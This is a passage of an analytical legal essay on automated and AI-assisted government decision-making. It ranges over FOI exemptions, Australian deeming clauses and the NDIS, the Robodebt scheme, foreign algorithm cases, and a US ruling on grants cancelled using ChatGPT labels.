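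The majority's approach could have strange consequences for information requests. If the transport department's software sent the resident a refusal that no officer had considered, there might be no decision at all. But Australian law treats an agency's failure to decide in time as a refusal, which the resident could challenge. If the software instead released the emails by mistake, the department might be able to disown the decision but could not get the emails back. Under Kerr's approach, both would be decisions, though not necessarily valid ones, and a court could set them aside.

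### Clauses that treat the computer's decision as an official's

Parliament can avoid the problem with a *deeming clause*, which makes something true in law whether or not it is true in fact. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is typical. It allows the Secretary, the head of the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Secretary's control. A decision made this way "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

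In *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, Jobberns and Guihot (2024) identified 35 Australian Acts that let computers make decisions, in areas including migration, patents and customs. Most of the amendments allowing this passed with little or no debate. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances in the same year. Many of the clauses are broad enough to cover discretionary decisions, even though the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved.

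A deeming clause settles who made a decision, but the decision must still meet the relevant legal test. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme that proved unlawful. If a similar clause applied to information requests and a program withheld a document without weighing the public interest, the agency head would be responsible for an unlawful refusal.

Section 23 of the FOI Act contains no such clause. Parliament has included one in dozens of other Acts, so an agency would struggle to argue that the omission doesn't matter.

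The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, also treats authority as something Parliament must grant. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated March 2026) requires "express legislative authority" for a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation. The legislation must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually a minister or someone senior in the agency.

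The note distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgment, such as deciding whether something is in the public interest. An agency that wants to automate a decision involving judgment should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. The note is not official policy and does not bind a court, but it was written by the people who write the statutes, and an agency that ignored it would have to explain why.

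### Automating discretion

Australia has since gone further for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which spends more than $50 billion a year on support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill to control the scheme's costs became law in August 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the resulting Act, *Securing the NDIS for Future Generations* (2026), as in force. The Act allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to automate "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind, which the majority had found missing in *Pintarich*.

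The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how this works. The chief executive must first arrange in writing for a program to act under a particular provision. For an evaluative decision, the chief executive must also issue a "standard operating procedure", which works as a decision tree. The answer is always yes if any circumstance in one set is present, and always no if any in another set is present. The program refers every other case to a human.

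The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to identify, and the chief executive must be satisfied that the outcomes match the decisions he or she would make. For example, a program could approve a claim for equipment that is below a set price, on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan. The law treats the approval as the chief executive's own. If the recipient is entitled to notice of a decision, the notice must disclose that a program made it. Existing rights to merits review remain.

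The House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026). The Senate made further changes in August, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none about automation.

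In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) opposed these powers when the bill was before Parliament. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed automated systems to make discretionary decisions. They wanted humans to make such decisions except where automation clearly benefited the person affected. They also objected that only the chief executive could replace a program's wrong decision, which might create long delays, and that the minister could later add provisions to the list.

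One of their complaints was that all the government's examples involved rejecting a claim. The equipment example in the revised memorandum involves approving a claim, but the definition of the actions a program can take still includes refusals.

The new power covers decisions under the disability legislation, not the FOI Act. The same agency could therefore let a program approve a shower chair but would still need an authorised officer to refuse an FOI request.

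In Germany, by contrast, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", an area of judgment in which courts defer to the authority. A later or more specific statute can depart from this rule. German courts also fully review many questions that involve weighing interests, so not every balancing exercise counts as discretion. An authority would still need a legal provision permitting automation.

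### Deciding by rule or case by case

The argument for the disability scheme's approach is that officials have always decided some things in bulk. Suppose the transport department's FOI manager writes a rule: "Withhold staff members' home phone numbers unless we have published them." She has considered the whole class of numbers, and the clerk who blacks out the 400th number adds nothing to her decision. If a program does the clerk's work, she has still decided every case under the rule. The results will probably also be more consistent than if ten officers decided separately.

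US law gives this some support. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered a journalist's request for a criminal record the FBI had compiled on a private citizen. It held that agencies could treat such requests as a category, without weighing privacy against the public interest each time, because the records revealed nothing about how the government behaved.

The opposing argument is that a legislature grants discretion because it cannot foresee every case, so the official must consider each one individually. The Ombudsman of New South Wales, whom Brennan and colleagues quote, concluded that a system's outputs will be unlawful if it stops an administrator exercising "genuine discretion". The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, records that the Law Council, which represents Australian lawyers, wanted some government decisions reserved for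 humans and a principled way of identifying them.

British courts have found a compromise between rules and discretion. In a 1970 case, the Board of Trade had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. It refused a grant to British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, reasoning that an authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

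This works less well for information requests. British Oxygen knew about its cylinders and could explain why they deserved an exception, but the resident has not seen the engineer's email and cannot point out what is unusual about it. Unless the agency looks for exceptions itself, there may be nobody to raise them.

Language models create another difficulty for the argument from rules. The manager can read her rule about phone numbers and predict what it will do. If she instead instructs a model to withhold advice "when the public interest favours it", she leaves that question to the model and reaches no conclusion about any document herself. Professor Jie Lu told the Senate inquiry that generative AI can produce different content from the same input. An agency can reduce this variation by adjusting the model's settings, but the manager still will not know which conclusions she has adopted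 until the model has run.

Brennan and colleagues also argue that even sophisticated AI can rarely assess an individual's circumstances with enough nuance. Better models may disprove this claim about capability, but even a model that weighed the public interest more wisely than any official would lack the authority to refuse a request.

### The phone number and the engineer's advice

The home phone number in the bridge email is a good candidate for a rule, although both US and Australian law call for some judgment about privacy. In practice, the answer for an unpublished home number is nearly always the same, and the manager can list most of the facts that would change it: the department has published the number, the engineer has agreed to its release, or the number is also used as an emergency line. A program could check for these facts and refer doubtful cases to an officer.

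The objection that discretion requires individual attention is therefore weak for the phone number, because someone has already considered what could change the decision. An Australian department would still lack authority to let the program decide alone, so an authorised officer should make the decision and put their name to it. A US agency could name the manager who wrote the rule and reasonably argue that she was responsible for each redaction. A British department could make a similar argument under *Carltona*, since no minister has to form an opinion about a phone number.

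The engineer's recommendation to close the bridge to lorries is much harder to handle by rule, because Australia's public interest test applies to a particular document at a particular time. The manager could write a rule to withhold all advice until a year after the decision, but it would treat advice about cracked bearings the same as advice about the colour of the railings. She could add exceptions for safety, for advice the press has already reported, and so on. At some point she would have to send the remaining cases to a person, as the disability scheme's procedure does when a case fits none of the listed circumstances.

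A language model could avoid that rigidity by assessing each document separately, but then it is hard to identify anyone who made the decision. The manager chose the model and wrote its instructions without knowing that the bridge existed. The person who sets a fixed rule has made a decision, though nobody has weighed the public interest in this particular email. A model may do something resembling that weighing, but no official has done it.

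In Britain, a decision about one bridge is probably too operational for the separate exemption for government policy-making, so the department would have to rely on section 36. A model could draft the submission to the minister, summarise the arguments and suggest an answer. But the exemption would not apply until the minister had formed an opinion, and Parliament would have to amend section 36 before a program could form that opinion instead.

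## What made Robodebt unlawful, and what follows for withholding?

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's welfare department ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to find people who had received too much in benefits. A statute let a computer make the department's decisions, but the debts it raised under the scheme were still unlawful. Australian FOI agencies don't yet have such a statute. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an agency could make the same legal mistake with a language model.

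### How the scheme produced a debt

The amount of a benefit depended on what the recipient earned each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The tax office held income figures for longer periods, such as a year.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided the tax figure equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline. If the person did not reply, or sent too little evidence, it treated the average as their real income and sent a second letter demanding repayment. The department could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts and add a penalty. It also used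 private debt collectors. Some of the periods were years earlier, and people often struggled to get payslips from former employers.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also that the tax record shows only her annual total, and that the benefit rule (simplified here) ignores the first $100 of fortnightly earnings and takes away 50 cents for each further dollar. The system would calculate:

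- **Assumed income:** $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- **Apparent overpayment:** ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
- **Apparent debt:** $450 × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing. But if her neighbour earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hid the earnings, he would owe $5,850. Their annual totals are identical, so only payslips or bank records could show which of them owed money. The mismatch gave the department a good reason to question them both, but it did not prove that either had a debt.

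### What the government conceded in court

No court ruled on averaging after a contested hearing. One nearly did in 2019, when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt. That March, a government solicitor advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department dropped the debt, avoided a ruling and kept the scheme going for another eight months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

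Deanna Amato, a local government worker, learned about her debt of $2,754 when Centrelink took her whole tax refund. It had sent eight letters to an old address. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, reports in its *Explainer* (2019) that after she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her earnings records from her former employer and her bank, which it could have done at the start. It then decided that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

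In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's averaged debt, a 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes their statement that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker", meaning nothing that tended to prove she had earned her income evenly through the year.

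The class action, *Prygodicz*, covered about 648,000 people and settled on the first day of the trial. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had already promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. Under the settlement, it paid a further $112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability.

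Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but his task was to decide whether the settlement was fair. With the government's consent, he also formally declared that a debt decision was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data. The declaration does not cover cases where the government had other evidence to support the average, such as evidence that the person probably earned a steady income. In its written defence, the government had gone further and admitted that a debt was invalid if it depended even partly on unsupported averaging.

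The declaration is a court order, but because nobody argued against it, a later court might give it less weight than a judgment reached after hearing both sides. Courts outside Australia need not follow it.

### What the inquiry found

In 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. A royal commission can investigate and make findings but cannot decide anyone's legal rights. Holmes concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

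Holmes traced the problem to before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a memo, the "Executive Minute", that the proposal would need a change in the law. Within weeks, the proposal went to Cabinet with a statement that no legislation was necessary and that the way of calculating income would not change. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had apparently been reversed.

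The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Serena Wilson, a senior official in social services, intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman, partly by leaving out the 2014 legal advice. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) notes a second finding of serious corrupt conduct, against Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services, for misleading social services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that the investigators did not find Morrison corrupt.

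The inquiry also made thousands of documents public, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class tried to appeal the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a larger one. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved payments of up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid money can take $1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Some relatives and partners of people whose deaths were linked to the debts can also claim.

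The new settlement included a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knew or did not care that they were acting unlawfully, and knew or did not care that they would probably cause harm. Beach thought the claim was stronger from 2017 onwards, but because the parties settled, no court had to decide it. He set aside the approval of the 2021 settlement and left Murphy's declaration in place.

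### Why the debts were invalid

The main defect was the lack of evidence. Amato's lawyers pointed out in their submissions, published by Victoria Legal Aid, that a debt could arise "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to the benefit. The department had to be satisfied of this before it demanded money, and average income did not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

The department also left people to disprove their debts. Amato's lawyers argued that this was unlawful in itself, because failing to answer a letter does not show that a person owes money. The government's concessions did not deal with this argument separately, and no court ruled on it. Its conclusion follows fairly directly from the lack of evidence, however, because missing Centrelink's deadline did not make the average any better as proof of a debt.

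The law also did not allow the department to replace fortnightly income with an average, and section 6A, the deeming clause for social security decisions, did not change that.

Ignoring legal doubts kept the scheme going, though it was not what made the debts invalid. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed benefit decisions afresh, had rejected averaging about 29 times. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question. Some early legal advice had also stayed in draft, and Holmes recommended that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. Her proposals for a legal framework and an auditor for automated decisions had not been put into effect by September 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

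None of these defects depended on the technology. The conditions in Murphy's declaration do not mention computers, and a debt would have been just as invalid if a clerk had done the same sums by hand. The Attorney-General's Department also considers that administrative law applies equally to decisions made by people and by automated systems. Better software would have helped only if the agency raising the debts had also obtained the missing payslips.

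### From a mismatch to an exemption flag

Suppose the transport department's software flags two sentences in the bridge engineer's email, one containing the home phone number and the other recommending that the bridge be closed to lorries. Anyone can check the phone number by reading the email. The recommendation is exempt as advice only if the head of roads had not yet decided by 4 March, which the email does not show.

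| | Robodebt | The engineer's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has | Annual income | The wording of the email |
| What it cannot tell | Earnings in each fortnight | Whether the decision was still open |
| Assumption that fills the gap | Equal earnings | The decision was still open |
| Where the evidence is | Payslips and bank records | The decision file |

If the department withheld the recommendation because of the flag alone, it would repeat Robodebt's central mistake. If it then told the resident to prove that the decision had already been made, it would repeat Robodebt's second mistake. US and Australian agencies bear the burden of justifying a refusal when a requester challenges it. The resident is also in a worse position than Amato, who could at least have looked for her old payslips, because the resident has never seen the email.

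An accuracy rate for thousands of emails does not show when the head of roads made this decision, even if the department's software is right about advice 95% of the time. That rate would be better evidence than an average that took no account of how people worked, and Murphy's declaration left room for "other evidence" to support an assumption. But the department could find out when the decision was made by opening the file, just as Centrelink could have telephoned Amato's employer.

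*Prygodicz* also offers some support for using software to find passages. Many class members had sent in payslips after receiving an automated letter, and the government had used the payslips to calculate a debt. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme tainted these debts too. Murphy, who was assessing the argument's chances and not making a final ruling, thought it would probably fail because the debts were based on accurate information about what people had earned. By the same reasoning, a software flag could properly prompt an officer to look at a passage, provided the officer then relied on evidence for the exemption.

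In a related argument, the government claimed that it could keep some of the money because certain people really had been overpaid, even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully. No court decided the point. Information requests could raise a similar problem. The head of roads may well have been undecided on 4 March, in which case the department was right to withhold the sentence but did so without good grounds. A court that decides the matter afresh could accept proper evidence later and uphold the refusal. The resident would have lost time, and perhaps the cost of a lawsuit, without getting the sentence.

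### Where the comparison weakens

Robodebt is a much weaker precedent against an officer who reads each flagged passage, checks the file and reaches a conclusion. The evidence then comes from the officer's work, and the flag only directs the officer to the passage. An officer who signs off on every flag without checking adds no evidence.

Unlike Robodebt, a refusal to release information also does not take anyone's tax refund or send debt collectors after them, so courts may be less likely to require strong proof before an agency acts. But they still require a lawful basis for withholding, and losing access to a safety warning about a bridge can matter more than losing a few hundred dollars.

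FOI software can also do harm when it fails to flag something. People whom Robodebt missed received no demand, but if an exemption tool misses the engineer's home number, the department may publish it. An agency therefore needs a sound basis for releasing a passage as well as for withholding one.

Finally, Robodebt's income averaging conflicted with a specific rule about fortnightly income. FOI laws set the tests for an exemption but generally do not specify how staff should find the passages that might meet them. Using a language model to search is therefore easier to defend than averaging was, as long as the agency applies the right test to what the model finds.

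### The Robodebt papers that stayed secret

While the scheme was running, people used FOI law to try to find out how it had started. Justin Warren, an IT expert, asked for the business case and the budget assumptions. The Information Commissioner granted him access to some documents, but he then lost at the tribunal. In September 2023, after six and a half years, his case was before the Full Federal Court (O'Donovan 2023, *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution*).

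The main obstacle was section 34 of Australia's FOI Act, which exempts Cabinet documents as a class, with no public interest test. It covers Cabinet submissions, their drafts, and papers written mainly to brief a minister about them. Services Australia, the welfare department's successor, relied on section 34 to withhold the Executive Minute of February 2015, arguing that nobody had officially disclosed Cabinet's role in approving Robodebt.

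This mattered because the scheme's defenders presented averaging as an unfortunate result of people failing to respond to letters, while the minute showed that it was part of the design from the beginning. Officials made these refusals without AI, and better software might not have changed them. A class exemption is relatively easy to automate, so a program that applied section 34 perfectly could have withheld the minute in seconds.

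Holmes proposed repealing section 34. She argued that a document should not be kept secret merely because it went to Cabinet, and that the Act's other exemptions gave enough protection. Hamilton (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, noted that the repeal was not one of Holmes's 57 numbered recommendations. The government accepted 49 of those in full and seven in principle, but did not support the repeal, according to The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission*.

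Holmes's evidence also bears on the claim that officials give franker advice when they expect it to stay secret. The officials who wrote the Robodebt papers had good reason to expect secrecy, yet she saw nothing in the briefings or Cabinet papers to suggest "any tendency to give full and frank advice" that disclosure might damage. O'Donovan calls this "the ideal control experiment", which is too strong for one scheme with no comparison, but it does show that secrecy doesn't guarantee frank advice.

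In October 2025, critics said that a new government FOI bill would widen the Cabinet exemption. The Point's *New research on proposed FOI laws show it would block access to* (2025) quotes Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, arguing that public access to Cabinet documents could have exposed and prevented Robodebt. Earlier release of the minute would certainly have exposed the warning about legislation, but it might not have stopped the scheme, since about 29 tribunal decisions had not.

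## How have other courts treated decisions shaped by algorithms?

Australia's government conceded that Robodebt was unlawful, but governments elsewhere have defended their algorithms in court. Judges have rarely objected to the use of software itself. Governments have lost when nobody could check a result, when an agency adopted a formula without telling the public, or when it kept a model's workings secret. They have tended to win when an official had independent reasons for the decision. Most of the cases concerned benefits, jobs or liberty, so their reasoning does not always apply to requests for records.

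### Scores that nobody could check

Several American cases depend on *due process*, the constitutional rule that the government may not take away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Property here includes a benefit that the law entitles someone to receive, and a job that an employer cannot end at will. To decide what procedure is fair, courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of reducing that risk.

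In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over the formula that set their yearly care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many budgets had fallen sharply, and the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, until the lawsuit forced it to. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula deprived people of care arbitrarily and so violated due process. The state had discarded many of the past records it meant to build the formula on, because they were incomplete or contained errors, and it had not kept testing the results. People could appeal, but the state had no written standards for deciding when to raise a budget. Winmill did not forbid formulas, and the state later agreed to develop a better one.

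In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged their school district's use of scores that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The district bought the scores from SAS, a software company that kept its calculations secret, and did not check the scores itself. It was also reluctant to correct mistakes, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

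Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He thought SAS was entitled to keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop dismissing people based on secret calculations. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to base dismissals on the scores while teachers could not verify them.

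There was therefore no final judgment. Smith rejected a separate argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because a public employer needs only a rational basis for such a policy, and that test is easy to pass. The teachers had more success with their complaint that they could not find mistakes in the scores. An agency with a fairly accurate system could still lose if the people it affects cannot find its mistakes.

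### A formula adopted without notice

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid needed. In 2016 the state's human services department switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups according to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Many people lost hours of care.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department. State law required the department to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment, but its notice had not explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. A trial judge struck the rule down the following year.

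The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate or fair, and an agency that loses on this ground can try again with a better notice. The ruling is still useful because the court treated the switch from professional judgment to a formula as a change in the rules, which the department could not present as merely a new way of handling paperwork.

### Models closed to inspection

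Environmental groups in the Netherlands challenged permits for farms that would release nitrogen near protected nature reserves. Officials had calculated the effects with a government program called AERIUS. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in time for a challenge, and without being asked. Otherwise the groups could not contest the results effectively and the court could not review them properly.

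The groups were objecting to permits that the government had given to other people, so they had not lost a benefit or a job themselves. The court was concerned that one side in the dispute knew how the calculation worked and the other did not. The D.C. Circuit had a similar concern when it introduced the Vaughn index.

The Dutch court struck down the whole nitrogen programme in 2019 because the programme failed to protect the reserves as EU law required. Publishing a computer program's assumptions lets people test its results but does not make them lawful.

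The Dutch government also used a system called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, which combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, partly because fraudsters might change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. People also did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them.

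The court found that a flag had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though officials still had to investigate before taking anything away. The EU's highest court later took a similar view of credit scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

Italy's Council of State has been more welcoming to automation. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country, and some found themselves far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted. The ministry could not give a satisfactory explanation. In rulings of April and December 2019, the court sided with the teachers but said that public bodies should be able to benefit from algorithms, on certain conditions:

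- **Knowability:** the people affected and the courts must be able to understand the algorithm, including who designed it, what data it uses and how it weighs them.
- **Human involvement:** a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination:** the authority must correct data and methods that produce discriminatory results.

The court also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts that the tool must be transparent. Smith had protected the teachers in a different way, letting SAS keep its secrets but questioning how the school district used the scores.

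In December, the Italian court saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, although German law generally does. But the first condition would be hard for a large language model to meet. An agency could publish the model's instructions and test results, yet neither would show how much weight the model gave to each word of the bridge engineer's email.

### Why some governments won

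Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer would not reveal how the program weighed the factors it used.

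In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered scores from a program called COMPAS. The defendant, Loomis, could check much of the information that went into the scores, because it came from public records and his own answers. The judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including one about the program's secrecy.

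The weakness in this reasoning is that Loomis could correct a wrong fact but could not challenge the weight the program gave to a correct one. A judge's assurance that the scores made no difference is also hard to test. Still, the judge gave reasons that a higher court could examine without access to the program.

Canadian judges have taken a similar approach to Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to view and process applications in bulk. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because Chinook had played a role. Justice Brown of the Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but found that an officer had made the decision. He thought the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence, and he found that it was.

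Chinook is a weak test case for AI because the immigration department describes it as a spreadsheet tool that presents information and does not recommend an outcome. In later cases, judges have also generally wanted some sign that the software affected the decision or the reasons, which applicants can rarely provide. This approach protects people against visibly bad decisions, but it protects them much less when software influences the outcome and the officer signs plausible reasons.

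### The chatbot and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which pays for research and public projects. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, held in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful. The ruling describes in unusual detail how officials used a language model's labels.

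The Endowment's staff had already rated grants for their links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then went through grants that the staff had not linked to DEI. For each one, he gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how the model would interpret the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

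ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. According to McMahon, the government ended 1,057 grants solely because it had identified them as related to DEI.

She suggested that the model might have inferred that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is speculation, and the wording of Fox's question is a simpler explanation, because nearly any cultural project relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion if one looks hard enough. An FOI officer who asked a model whether an email related at all to someone's privacy would also get many false positives.

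The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon found no distinction between the two, because DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with the model's explanation.

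McMahon therefore judged the labels as if officials had written them. McMahon held that ending grants because of the views they seemed to express violated the First Amendment. The government had also violated equal protection, because in hundreds of cases the model's explanation relied solely on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. One rejected project was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. The model's explanation was that the massacre had affected Black civil rights. Fox had not told the model to avoid such grounds, and he later testified that he agreed with this label.

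The ruling also addressed who had decided to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over the grants to the Endowment's chair and none to DOGE. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He objected to some of the cancellations but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". DOGE staff rejected his advice, drafted the letters and put his name at the bottom. McMahon called his signature "a fig leaf" because he had not really decided anything.

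That part of the ruling does not depend on AI, because DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read every application in full. If McDonald had asked ChatGPT the same question and adopted the answers himself, there would have been no argument about DOGE's authority, but the constitutional objections would have remained.

McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make decisions. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear that claim in a grant dispute, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The undecided claim was the most relevant to ordinary uses of AI because it would have tested whether an agency can reasonably rely on labels nobody has checked. The ruling therefore establishes that an agency is responsible for a model's labels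 when it adopts them, but does not settle how accurate those labels must be. The government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### How the chatbot's role came to light

US courts normally review an agency's decision on the *administrative record*, the material that was before the agency when it decided. The government first produced a record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. One version of the cancellation letter cited the agency's "needs and priorities" and the President's agenda, but didn't mention DEI or a chatbot. A researcher who received it could not have told from it that a language model's one-line answer had contributed to the cancellation.

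This affected the result. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech and other grounds. On the limited evidence then available, Judge McMahon did not think the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but they won on that claim ten months later.

In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) found that the government had not made a good-faith review of the files of everyone involved. She ordered officials to give evidence under oath, and the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as privileged, but the Clearinghouse reports that she rejected every ground it gave and ordered it to produce them.

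The Canadian approach of looking only at the decision and the record would have worked badly here, because the original record left out the model. A court that reviews a machine-assisted decision on its stated reasons has to be able to trust that those are the real reasons.

### From benefits and jobs to records

Due process will rarely help someone who has asked for government records. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court said there is no constitutional right to all the information that FOI laws provide. The resident who wants the bridge emails has a statutory right, which Congress could narrow. A person fighting deportation might argue that a fair hearing requires access to their own immigration file, but that argument would rest on their right to a fair hearing rather than on the FOI request.

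The position in Europe is less clear. In a 2016 case against Hungary, the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression can include access to official information, particularly for journalists and campaign groups that inform the public. They might be able to use some of the reasoning in the SyRI case, but that case concerned the privacy of people whose data the government had analysed, which is a different interest from access to the government's emails.

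FOI statutes make up for some of this. The disabled people in Idaho had to show that the formula was unreliable, whereas in a US FOI case the agency bears the burden of proof. The Houston teachers had no way to check their scores, but a judge in an FOI case can read a blacked-out sentence and decide whether it is exempt.

That same power lets the judge uphold a redaction that software chose almost at random if the agency later justifies it with proper evidence, so the model's faults may not matter. In the grants case, by contrast, McMahon would not let the government rely on explanations it had made up afterwards.

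The defects in the other cases still have counterparts in FOI work, some closer than others:

| Ruling | What went wrong | Possible counterpart in the bridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho; Houston | People could not check or correct a result | Nobody at the department can say why the software redacted a passage |
| Arkansas | A formula replaced judgment without public notice | A standing instruction to the software changes what the department withholds |
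| AERIUS | The other side could not see the assumptions | The search tool drops emails below an undisclosed cut-off score |
| Humanities grants | Officials adopted labels without review | An outside contractor accepts every flag and an FOI officer's name goes on the letter |

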